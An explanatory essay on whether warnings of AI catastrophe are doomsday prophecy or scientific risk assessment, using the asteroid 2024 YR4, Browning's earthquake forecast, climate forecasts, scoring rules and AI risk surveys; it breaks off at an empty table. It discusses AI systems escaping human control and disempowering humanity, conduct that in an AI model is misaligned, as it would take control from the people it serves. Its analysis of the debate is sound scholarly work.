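# Features said to distinguish doomsday prophecy from scientific risk assessment

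## What the distinction is and who uses it against AI warnings

People have prophesied the end of the world throughout recorded history, and every predicted date so far has passed without it. The scientific study of how humanity might end is much newer and covers nuclear war, asteroid impacts, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers think that future systems could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave people permanently without a say in their own future. Critics often reply that such warnings are a modern form of prophecy. Defenders say they are risk assessment, the same kind of work that engineers do on dams and epidemiologists do on viruses. Settling the dispute requires features that distinguish prophecy from risk assessment, and some reason to trust those features.

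The best-known version of the charge comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He published a nearly 7,000-word essay in praise of AI on the firm's website, a16z, on June 6, 2023, as Guzman reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023). Andreessen wrote that the movement worried about AI risk has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Millenarianism is the belief that a total transformation of society is near, and that a devoted group will bring it about or survive it. He quoted Wikipedia's definition and added the AI equivalents in brackets: the transformation is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events are bans and airstrikes on data centers, and the reward of the faithful is to have been right all along. He also called the position unscientific, asking "What is the testable hypothesis?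 What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that the usual answer is that nobody can prove the disaster won't happen.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws a similar distinction, but he believes the danger is real and uses the distinction to sort good arguments from bad ones within the field, whereas Andreessen uses it to dismiss the field. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay of January 2026, warns against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action that their evidence did not justify. A footnote applies the same complaint to prophecies of salvation by AI. Amodei rejects the view that misalignment, an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, is inevitable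 or even probable from first principles, but he still calls it a real risk with a measurable probability.

Many critics made the charge again in the fall of 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years. The title of Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) sums up the popular response. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wrote that the physicist Stephen Hawking's "prophecies" had carried guru-like weight. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, criticized the use of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. It seemed to him like a number people make up when the question is too tangled to think through. The blogger Scott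 Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, called this a forecast of "an AI doomsday", and Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as dismissing such percentages as "moods with decimal points".

The charge has older and sharper versions. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and compared it to string theory, which is fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment, according to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). The startup Mechanize has called the case for AI doom theology. Other sides of the debate face the same accusation. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, accuses the AI companies of "summoning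 an AI messiah", and The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes the backlash that Andreessen joined as a religion in its own right. Since both sides can so easily apply the label to each other, it probably does little to tell them apart.

### Prophecy, risk assessment and the idea of extinction

A doomsday prophecy is an announcement that the world or the present order will end, based on revelation, a sacred text, a pattern in history or a person's special insight. A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, using methods and evidence that others can check. The harm at issue here is an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control, caused by AI systems.

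Neither definition depends on whether the claim is true, so a prophecy can turn out to be right by luck and a risk assessment can be terrible. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates and found some very poor ones in wide circulation. For example, two sets of researchers estimated the chance that influenza experiments would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that the infection then spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Both are still risk assessments, because a reader can find the inputs that differ and argue about them. The same standard applies to subjective probabilities, which express a degree of belief rather than a counted frequency. Beard and colleagues point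 out that anyone who offers one should explain their reasons so that others can challenge it. A percentage posted on social media without reasons does not yet meet that condition.

Assessing the risk of human extinction required the idea that humanity could end completely, which prophecy had never supplied. Beard and Bronson (2023) observe in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that in religious accounts humanity always carries on somehow, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through a cycle of rebirth. The historian Thomas Moynihan dates the idea of extinction to the eighteenth century and credits three new sciences with making it thinkable: the study of the Earth, the study of populations and the mathematics of risk.

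Even with fossil evidence, an old assumption made it hard to accept that extinction could be permanent. Historians call it the principle of plenitude, the idea that whatever can exist will exist sooner or later, so anything lost must return. Robert Hooke argued in the seventeenth century that earthquakes had wiped out whole species, and Edmond Halley speculated that a comet might destroy all living things, but both assumed that people would reappear afterwards. Charles Lyell, one of the founders of modern geology, thought the iguanodon might one day return to the woods. In the late 1850s, while considering Darwin's theory, he finally conceded in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be the same for humans as for animals. Beard and Bronson trace the first mention of self-improving machines causing human extinction to Samuel Butler in 1863, only a few years later.

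In *X-Risk*, Moynihan (2020) concludes that concern about extinction is a modern idea, not a secular version of religious apocalypse. This counters the claim that the subject itself is religious, but it is much less useful for judging a particular warning, because people can think about a modern idea in a religious way. Whether AI warnings retell a religious story depends on the arguments people make.

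### Five markers and three questions

A marker is a feature of a claim, or of the people making it, that someone offers as a sign of prophecy or of risk assessment. Five are common. A risk assessor is supposed to give a probability rather than name a date, as a prophet does. An assessment is also supposed to say what will happen if some condition holds, whereas prophecies are unconditional, a contrast the philosopher Karl Popper made famous. It should describe a mechanism, a chain of causes whose links other people can test. Its authority should come from methods and institutions open to question rather than from one person's gift. Finally, an assessor should revise the estimate when the evidence changes, instead of defending the original claim as a prophet would.

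All five concern how someone arrived at a claim and holds it. The word "cult" implies much more, and Andreessen's essay shows how easily three separate questions can be confused. His argument that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster is a claim that the warning is false. His demand for a testable hypothesis is about whether the warning is well supported. The cult passage, and his remark that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers", are about how the believers behave and what motivates them.

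Any combination of answers is possible. A sect might believe something true for bad reasons. A careful forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster has made no mistake if the disaster doesn't happen, since it shouldn't happen nine times out of ten. A group's behavior is some evidence of how well its claims are supported, because a group that punishes dissent will let weak arguments through. But it is very little evidence of whether a machine could disempower its makers. Andreessen partly concedes this when he says that a moral panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about, and that one should weigh the arguments on their merits.

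The exchange between Pinker and Alexander shows how hard the three are to keep apart, even for people who are trying. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading the view that people fear AI because they are male, or cannot be trusted because of their unconventional lives. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied this and replied that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, but he stood by his judgment that most doomer scenarios are preposterous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argued that each generation of AI models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He also reviewed Pinker's doubts about AI progress from 2019, 2022 and 2023, which later models overtook. That record is a fair reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of AI capabilities, but it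 doesn't show whether very capable AI would be lethal.

A week later, Alexander (2026) addressed the question of motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The survey is decent evidence that the worry extends well beyond one subculture or one industry's marketing. It is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because it records the researchers' conclusions but not their reasoning.

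### What a marker has to do

A marker is useful only if it appears more often in one kind of claim than in the other. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a piece of evidence appears if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In an invented archive of 1,000 warnings about the end of the world, 100 are prophecies and 900 are risk assessments. In this archive, 60% of the prophecies name an exact day, but only 3% of the assessments do, so the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20. Since 60 prophecies and 27 assessments name an exact day, a warning that does so has a 69% chance of being a prophecy.

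Frightening language is a far worse sign of prophecy. Suppose it appears in 90% of the prophecies and 60% of the assessments, since people who have calculated something frightening tend to sound frightened. It is then only 1.5 times as common in prophecies as in assessments. Of the 630 warnings in the archive that use it, 90 are prophecies, or 14%, compared with 10% of all the warnings in the archive.

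That starting figure is the base rate, or how often something occurs in a relevant group of cases, before considering the details of a particular case. It matters as much as the marker. If half the archive had been prophecies, an exact day would have raised the probability of prophecy to 95%.

Like frightening language, Andreessen's annotated definition of millenarianism can fit sound warnings as well as unsound ones. The chemists who warned in the 1970s that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer also foresaw a drastic change in the world, asked for a worldwide ban and formed a small, committed group. With the right words in the brackets, the passage would describe them too, and they were correct. A definition that fits sound warnings about as often as unsound ones has a likelihood ratio near 1, however closely a particular warning seems to match it. Multiplying the ratios of several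 markers as if they were independent can also exaggerate the case by counting the same evidence more than once. For example, someone who gets a date from scripture will usually present it as unconditional and on sacred authority, so those three markers occur together.

Even a strong marker shows only what kind of claim one is looking at. Concluding that a prophecy is false requires a second base rate, the share of such claims that come true. That share depends on the reference class, the group of past cases one chooses to count. Critics of AI warnings have chosen different groups. An essay on the site of the Social Science Research Council compares the warnings with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, most of them religious. Issues & Insights groups Coxon with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in 1970, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Andreessen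 uses panics over new technologies such as electric lighting, cars and radio, and he admits that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes. The choice is fairly easy for asteroid impacts, because there is a record of earlier impacts to count, but there is no such record for machines more capable than people.

### Sagan's standard

If past cases cannot settle the matter, the evidence for the particular claim has to count for more. The astronomer Carl Sagan began *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) by demanding that apocalyptic predictions meet "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake.

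This seems odd because risk is probability multiplied by severity, so high stakes normally justify acting on a smaller probability, and hence on thinner evidence. The two ideas are compatible if believing a warning is separated from acting on it. A modest chance of extinction can justify precautions with few drawbacks, but drastic measures need much better evidence because they do great harm if the warning is wrong. Amodei reasons this way about AI. He favors limited rules now and says that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than exists today.

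Sagan also acknowledged that nobody can verify the long-term effects of a nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". He offered a mechanism instead, in which smoke from burning cities and dust from the explosions would block sunlight and chill the ground. He and his colleagues ran several dozen war scenarios and varied each important quantity across its range of uncertainty. Almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a conference, and other groups made half a dozen calculations that agreed. Sagan also had to explain why hundreds of megatons of atmospheric bomb tests had produced no such cooling. He answered that the tests were spread over many years and took place over desert, tundra and coral atolls, where they set no fires.

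Sagan's critics held him to the same standard. Seitz (2016), in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, argues that evidence strong enough to meet it never arrived and that the process behind the claims was far from transparent. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who doubted that Sagan's team knew what they were talking about. Seitz objects to the calculations and how the team made them, both of which an outsider can check.

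## Whether naming a date marks a prophecy

Doomsday prophets are best known for naming the day the world will end. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, calculated from the Bible that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011, and he was certain of it. Naming a date and being certain are separate features, though people tend to treat them as one because prophecies like Camping's are so familiar. A person can be certain of a claim or give it a probability, whether or not it includes a date.

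| | Stated as certain | Stated as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Dated** | Camping's Judgment Day, May 21, 2011; the total solar eclipse of July 16, 2186 | Asteroid 2024 YR4, which at one point had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032 |
| **Undated** | The return of Christ in Matthew's Gospel | Scott Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will cause human extinction |

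Many religious believers expect the end of the world but refuse to name a day. In Matthew 24:36 Jesus tells his disciples that nobody knows the day or the hour, not even the angels. In 1516 the Fifth Lateran Council of the Catholic Church forbade preachers to announce a fixed time for the Last Judgment. Believers who follow this teaching are certain that the end will come and regard anyone who dates it as presumptuous. Astronomers routinely name dates centuries ahead. They can time the eclipse of 2186 to within minutes. In February 2025 NASA's table of risky asteroids included 1950 DA, with a 0.039% chance of hitting Earth in 2880, according to B2B Local's *NASA lowers impact risk of city killer asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025).

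Lists of failed prophecies make dates look more typical of prophecy than they are, because undated prophecies can't fail on a known day and so are rarely listed. A forecast that gives a probability can still rest on a poor method. Iben Browning gave 50% odds of a major earthquake in the American Midwest in early December 1990, and seismologists found no basis for those odds.

Many forecasts give a window instead of a day, such as the ten years in Evan Hubinger's warning about AI. People can check these forecasts once the window ends.

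### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was between 40 and 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to end the world. Astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the chance reached 3.1% on February 18, 2025, the highest the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency (ESA), which does its own calculations, put the peak at 2.8%. One more night of observations cut NASA's figure to 1.5%, and the next night's cut it to 0.28%. A week after the peak, ESA's figure was 0.001% (*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025).

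The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise for weeks and then fall to zero even if nobody exaggerated the danger. A few weeks of observations cannot fix an orbit exactly, so many slightly different orbits fit the data, and each puts the asteroid in a different place on the date of the possible impact. The probability of an impact is the share of those orbits that end in one. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025), a study of how a collision with the Moon would affect satellites, calculated the chance of that collision by simulating copies of the asteroid on different possible orbits. Of these copies, 410 hit the Moon, which gave a probability of 4.1% and implies about 10,000 in all.

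Astronomers knew the plane of 2024 YR4's orbit well but were much less sure how far along its path the asteroid would be, so its possible positions formed a long, thin line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is 100 Earths long, that every position on it is equally likely, and that Earth sits somewhere on it. The chance of an impact is 1%. New observations then rule out half of the line. About half the time, Earth is in that half, and the chance drops to zero. Otherwise, Earth is still on the line, which is now 50 Earths long, so the chance doubles to 2%. Another halving would either drop the chance to zero or raise it to 4%.

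The average of zero and 2% is 1%, so nobody could have known from the original figure which way it would move. In this example, the chance of impact rises to 4% in one case out of four, and one in 25 of those cases ends in an impact, so the overall chance is still 1%. ESA had explained the pattern in *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022), almost three years before anyone found 2024 YR4. An asteroid on course to hit Earth would start out the same way, but its chance of impact would keep rising to 100%.

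The range of possible positions moved off Earth but still covered the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% to 1.7% during the same days in February 2025, and later to 4.3%. The asteroid then became too faint for ground-based telescopes and was not expected to be visible to them again until 2028. The James Webb Space Telescope detected it on February 18 and 26, 2026.

*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes where the asteroid will pass as a distance along a line running past Earth. To hit the Moon, the asteroid would have to pass between 257,870 and 260,500 km. Before the new observations, the best estimate was 269,000 km, with a standard error of 23,000 km. Assuming a bell curve, that gives about a 4.2% chance of a collision. The new estimate was 280,610 km, with a standard error of 720 km. The nearest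 edge of the impact range was now 20,110 km away, or about 28 standard errors, so the chance of a collision was effectively zero.

The earlier estimate had not been a mistake, since the asteroid was only about half a standard error from the position the old orbit predicted, which is an ordinary difference. NASA (2026) ruled out the lunar impact on March 5 and explained that astronomers had located the asteroid more precisely and that its path had not changed.

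The date was the most certain part of the forecast. It came from the same orbital calculation as the rest, and it stayed at December 22, 2032 while the probability rose and fell. When alarm was highest, NASA had also explained that the chance would drop to zero if Earth fell outside the range of the asteroid's possible positions. Anyone with the observations could calculate both the date and the odds, whereas Camping's date depended on his reading of scripture.

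### Seventy-nine climate forecasts

Forecasts of climate catastrophe are a harder case, because both scientists and campaigners make them and the events are far less predictable than an orbit. In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University studied 79 forecasts of a climate apocalypse, the oldest from 1970. The dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 forecasts had failed. About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty, according to the university's summary of the study.

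The average time to the predicted apocalypse also barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 made later. This is partly because different people made similar guesses at different times, which is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But Rode also named forecasters who had repeated themselves. Prince Charles, now King Charles III, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" by a certain date and gave a new date when the old one expired. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had been predicting environmental collapse since 1970 and called his predictions nearly certain. For the asteroid, forecasters kept the same date and revised the probability. Setting a new date with the same confidence, as Prince Charles did, seems a much better sign of prophecy than naming a date.

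Whether a forecaster admits uncertainty also helps distinguish scientists from other people. In Rode and Fischbeck's figures, scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs. A mention of uncertainty therefore favors a scientist by a likelihood ratio of more than 81 divided by 50, or about 1.6. An omission is more informative, because scientists left uncertainty out of only 19% of their forecasts and other people left it out of more than half, which gives a ratio of at least 2.6 in favor of a non-scientist. If forecasts were drawn equally from the two groups, one that omitted uncertainty would have at least a 72% chance of coming from a non-scientist.

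This is modestly useful, but it identifies the forecaster's profession rather than the quality of the forecast. Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist. Forecasts that left out uncertainty also had more online search results, so readers see a skewed sample. In the abstract of *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science.

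The sample does not show that forecasters who mention uncertainty are more often right. Every expired forecast failed, whether cautious or confident. This was almost inevitable because, as Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can see the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails. Counting all 48 as wrong is also unfair to any forecaster who gave the disaster only a small chance.

Rode advised scientists to make small predictions first, because people who see those come true will have some reason to believe the big ones. Fischbeck wanted regular forecasts of many climate variables, with stated uncertainties, so that the public could learn how accurate each forecaster was.

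### Dates in AI warnings

Critics of AI warnings often say the doomsday dates have already passed. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf" problem in which companies kept releasing new systems, the world did not end, and people were starting to discount the warnings.

Most of the dates given in the AI debate are for a capability, such as AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, rather than for a catastrophe. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, expected AI to become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast runs until 2043. People who think the danger is exaggerated also give capability dates. One of them, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

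The more dangerous someone thinks a capability is, the closer their date for its arrival comes to being a doomsday date. Suppose two people both give superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. One thinks it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, which implies a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligence built by 2035. The other thinks it would have a 95% chance, which implies 47.5%, so that person's capability date is nearly a doomsday date.

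The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is close to the second position. Yudkowsky has argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI writes that it would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. It admits that no formal method can predict the year. MIRI argues that inventors are better at judging whether something is possible than when it will happen, and gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 thought powered flight was fifty years off and helped achieve it two years later. It also mentions fusion power, which has been predicted to be twenty years away for half a century. MIRI's own range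 would be comparable if it kept moving later as the years passed, as the climate forecasts did.

The best-known public warnings about AI give no date for a catastrophe. They include the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that hundreds of researchers and executives signed that May, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* the same year. Yudkowsky's article expresses great confidence that building superintelligence would be fatal, so it belongs closer to the Gospel than to the asteroid in the table. Its argument is no better for omitting a date, even though this means that no passing deadline can prove it wrong.

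In early 2025 an AI safety advocate examined the "crying wolf" charge in an online post and asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. Nobody supplied one that met those criteria. The search was fairly weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the advocate's followers were mostly sympathetic, but any critic with a good example had a strong incentive to offer it.

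Instead, they mostly offered proposals for regulation. In 2023, for example, the nonprofit The Future Society recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, because such models might pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Developers had already passed that level without disaster. The post's author thought the threshold was a mistake, but proposing a rule against a small chance of disaster is not the same as predicting the disaster. Another common example is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of its language model GPT-2 over concerns about disinformation and other misuse. The accusation that came closest to being accurate concerned StopAI, a protest group. It had allegedly claimed that every model above the same 10^23 threshold risked causing extinction and then removed the claim from its website, but the post's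 author could not verify this.

Some of Yudkowsky's early forecasts are closer to a doomsday prediction whose date has passed. The researcher Ben Garfinkel collected several of them in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity by default unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he guessed that between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010, his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans.

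Both dates passed, but neither was for an AI catastrophe. The first was for a nanotechnology catastrophe, and AI was supposed to save humanity from it. The second was for when AI would reach a certain capability, and Yudkowsky called it a guess that depended on funding. He has since disowned his writing from that period, and Garfinkel acknowledges deliberately choosing bad examples. Garfinkel still considers the nanotechnology forecast relevant because Yudkowsky expected a new technology to kill everyone within about a decade, which is very similar to what he later believed about AI. That is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it has little bearing on Hinton or the many researchers who reached their worries separately.

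Other critics object that AI warnings cannot be proved wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the startup Mechanize, make this complaint in the title of their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A critic can fairly accuse one person of missing a deadline and another of never setting one, but both complaints cannot apply to the same claim. Refusing to give a date is honest when the evidence doesn't support one, as MIRI argues about superintelligence. But it leaves outsiders with less to check, so anyone who does it needs to offer another way to test the warning.

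Some AI warnings now have deadlines. The economist Bryan Caplan described one in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The optimist has to pay first because nobody could collect after the end of the world. The bet sets a clear date, but the probability Yudkowsky gave to doom is much less clear. The terms could mean he thought doom by 2030 was about as likely as not. However, doubling the money over 13 years also amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which a borrower might accept without expecting the world to end. A second pessimist, Greg Colburn, later accepted a similar bet, as Caplan reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

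Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade will expire at about the same time as Caplan's first bet, and Hubinger's ten-year window will close in 2036. Human survival past those dates would be consistent with both Coxon's "could" and Hubinger's "above 10%", although many such windows closing without incident would count against the people who keep setting them. The scenario *AI 2027* put a year in its title, and the dates it forecast have since been revised. The advocate who looked for failed predictions in 2025 set a deadline for the whole movement, saying that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

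## When a stated probability means something

Anyone can put a number on a guess, so a probability makes a forecast more scientific only if a method produced it. Iben Browning had almost no method when he gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, on December 2 or 3, 1990, give or take two days. He was a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology who sold a newsletter and gave talks to business groups. He believed that the gravity of the Moon and Sun, which slightly deforms solid rock as well as moving the sea, could set off faults already close to breaking. Three earthquakes above magnitude 8 had struck near New Madrid in the winter of 1811–12, and an unusually strong tide was due in early December 1990.

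The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the US Geological Survey (USGS), at first thought the forecast too insignificant to evaluate. In September, as public concern grew, the USGS asked for a full review, which a working group of eleven scientists delivered on October 18. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reprints the review alongside its own history of the episode.

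The group first found that extensive statistical searches had not proven that tides trigger earthquakes. It then checked whether this tide was unusual. The load on the rock would be 0.6% greater than on December 30, 1982, and slightly less than on December 19, 1964. Neither day had brought a significant earthquake. The extra stress was smaller than changes in air pressure often cause.

Browning's reputation rested on his claims to have predicted the eruption of Mount St. Helens in 1980 and the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. The working group compared his lists of dangerous dates with actual earthquakes and eruptions and found that they matched no better than chance. It also rejected the San Francisco claim. December 3 first appeared in a table he wrote by hand in 1985, which listed 35 dangerous days over seven and a half years. The table gave a latitude for that date but did not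 mention New Madrid. With so many dates and the whole planet to choose from, some disaster was likely to happen near one of the dates.

Seismologists at Memphis State University calculated that the ordinary odds of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the New Madrid zone in any two-day period were about 1 in 60,000. Browning's figure of 50% was about 30,000 times as high. In a call with the council's vice-chairman, he described it as "an estimate from observation".

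The working group concluded that the prediction had no scientific validity and that December 2–3 was no more dangerous than any other two days. It also told residents to take the long-term danger seriously, because statistical studies of the zone gave about a 50% chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake within 15 to 30 years. The two forecasts for these faults gave the same probability, but only the seismologists' figure came from a record of earthquakes that other people could count.

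The verdict did little to calm the public. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their insurance, and school closures kept up to 40,000 of the state's students at home on December 3. About 30 television and radio vans drove to New Madrid, but no earthquake came. According to LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future*, a textbook chapter on earthquake forecasting, the town canceled its Christmas parade, and the scientists' rejection of the prediction unintentionally made the story bigger. David Stewart, who directed an earthquake center at Southeast Missouri State University, had vouched for Browning's record, so reporters could quote him against the seismologists.

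### What one miss can show

The quiet day was weak evidence against Browning's 50%. It had a 50% chance of happening if his theory was right and was almost certain if the ordinary base rate was right. It was therefore about twice as likely under the base rate, so the odds on his theory should have roughly halved. Someone who had given the theory a 10% chance beforehand should have come down to about 5%.

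A correct forecast would have changed far more. An earthquake was 30,000 times as likely on Browning's theory as on the base rate, so even someone who had given the theory one chance in 1,000 should then have been about 97% sure of it. A forecaster who gives even odds on a very rare event can lose half of a small amount of credibility if it doesn't happen, or gain a great deal if it does. The seismologists had good reason to reject the forecast in October, because their case against the theory was already much stronger than any evidence a quiet December 3 could add to it.

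Browning's bolder claims could be tested. Stewart reported in a memo that Browning saw an 87% chance of at least one earthquake at New Madrid, in Tokyo or on California's Hayward fault, and was "virtually 100% certain" of a major one somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north. The USGS catalog shows no earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater anywhere from November 25 to December 10. If "virtually 100%" meant 99%, the theory implied only a 1% chance of no major earthquake in that band. Most weeks pass without one there, so the odds that the theory was right should have fallen nearly a hundredfold.

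Reputable scientists can fail in this way too. In 1984 the USGS gave a 95% chance that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, between 1987 and 1993. Six earthquakes had hit the village since 1857, usually about 22 years apart, but no seventh had come by January 1993. If earthquakes there came at random, once every 22 years on average, six years without one would have had a 76% chance, while the forecast had given it 5%. The odds favoring the forecast over this random model therefore fell by a factor of about 15. The forecast had a much better basis than Browning's 50%, but its failure counted more heavily against it because 95% was a stronger claim.

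Forecasters use scoring rules to add up such results over many questions. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The Parkfield forecast scored 0.95², or about 0.90, and would have scored 0.0025 if the earthquake had come on time. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the gap is always a half.

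If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score will on average be *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the event's unpredictability, and nobody can reduce it. The second term is zero when the forecaster gives the true chance, so the scoring rule rewards people for stating what they believe.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who says there is a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help anyone predict a particular toss. A good forecaster also has to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Both qualities show up only over many forecasts, so they can't be judged from a single earthquake or extinction.

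### How people put numbers on extreme events

When there are too few past events to score a forecaster, outsiders have to examine how the forecaster reached the probability. Beard and colleagues compared the methods in use, and each method lets outsiders check something different.

The simplest way to estimate a disaster's probability is to count past events. Anyone can check the count, but the record may be too short. A disaster with a 0.4% chance of happening each year has a 67% chance of not appearing in a century of data. One remedy is to include near misses, such as asteroids that passed close to Earth. Another is to extrapolate from small events to large ones, as researchers have done for pandemics and terrorist attacks. Other people can check the extrapolation against the small events, but they have to take it on trust for the largest ones.

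Large scientific models, such as those for the climate or asteroid orbits, offer better checks because researchers constantly compare them with observations. Beard and colleagues rate them highly for rigor but warn that most were not designed to model catastrophes. An extreme result may reflect a real danger or a failure of the model.

Engineers use fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backward through everything that could cause it. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 years and the disaster requires both to fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If one power cut would disable both safeguards, the chance could be close to 1 in 100. A critic can point to the branch where the analyst overlooked the power cut, even if the disaster has never happened.

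When none of this is possible, researchers ask experts for estimates. Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. To do this well, researchers can first ask each expert questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who did best. They can also run a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. But researchers can't test how well experts predict human extinction, because it has never happened.

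Forecasting tournaments score predictions and award prizes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified "superforecasters", who predicted world events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts. Their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than a year ahead. For outcomes decades away, organizers sometimes reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to try hard, but it doesn't check their answers against what actually happens.

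### Surveys and tournaments on AI

The figures people quote for p(doom) come from expert opinion and tournaments, so they allow only the weaker checks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a slightly altered version.

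The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament in late 2022, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls it the best exercise of its kind. The institute now surveys a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

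| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
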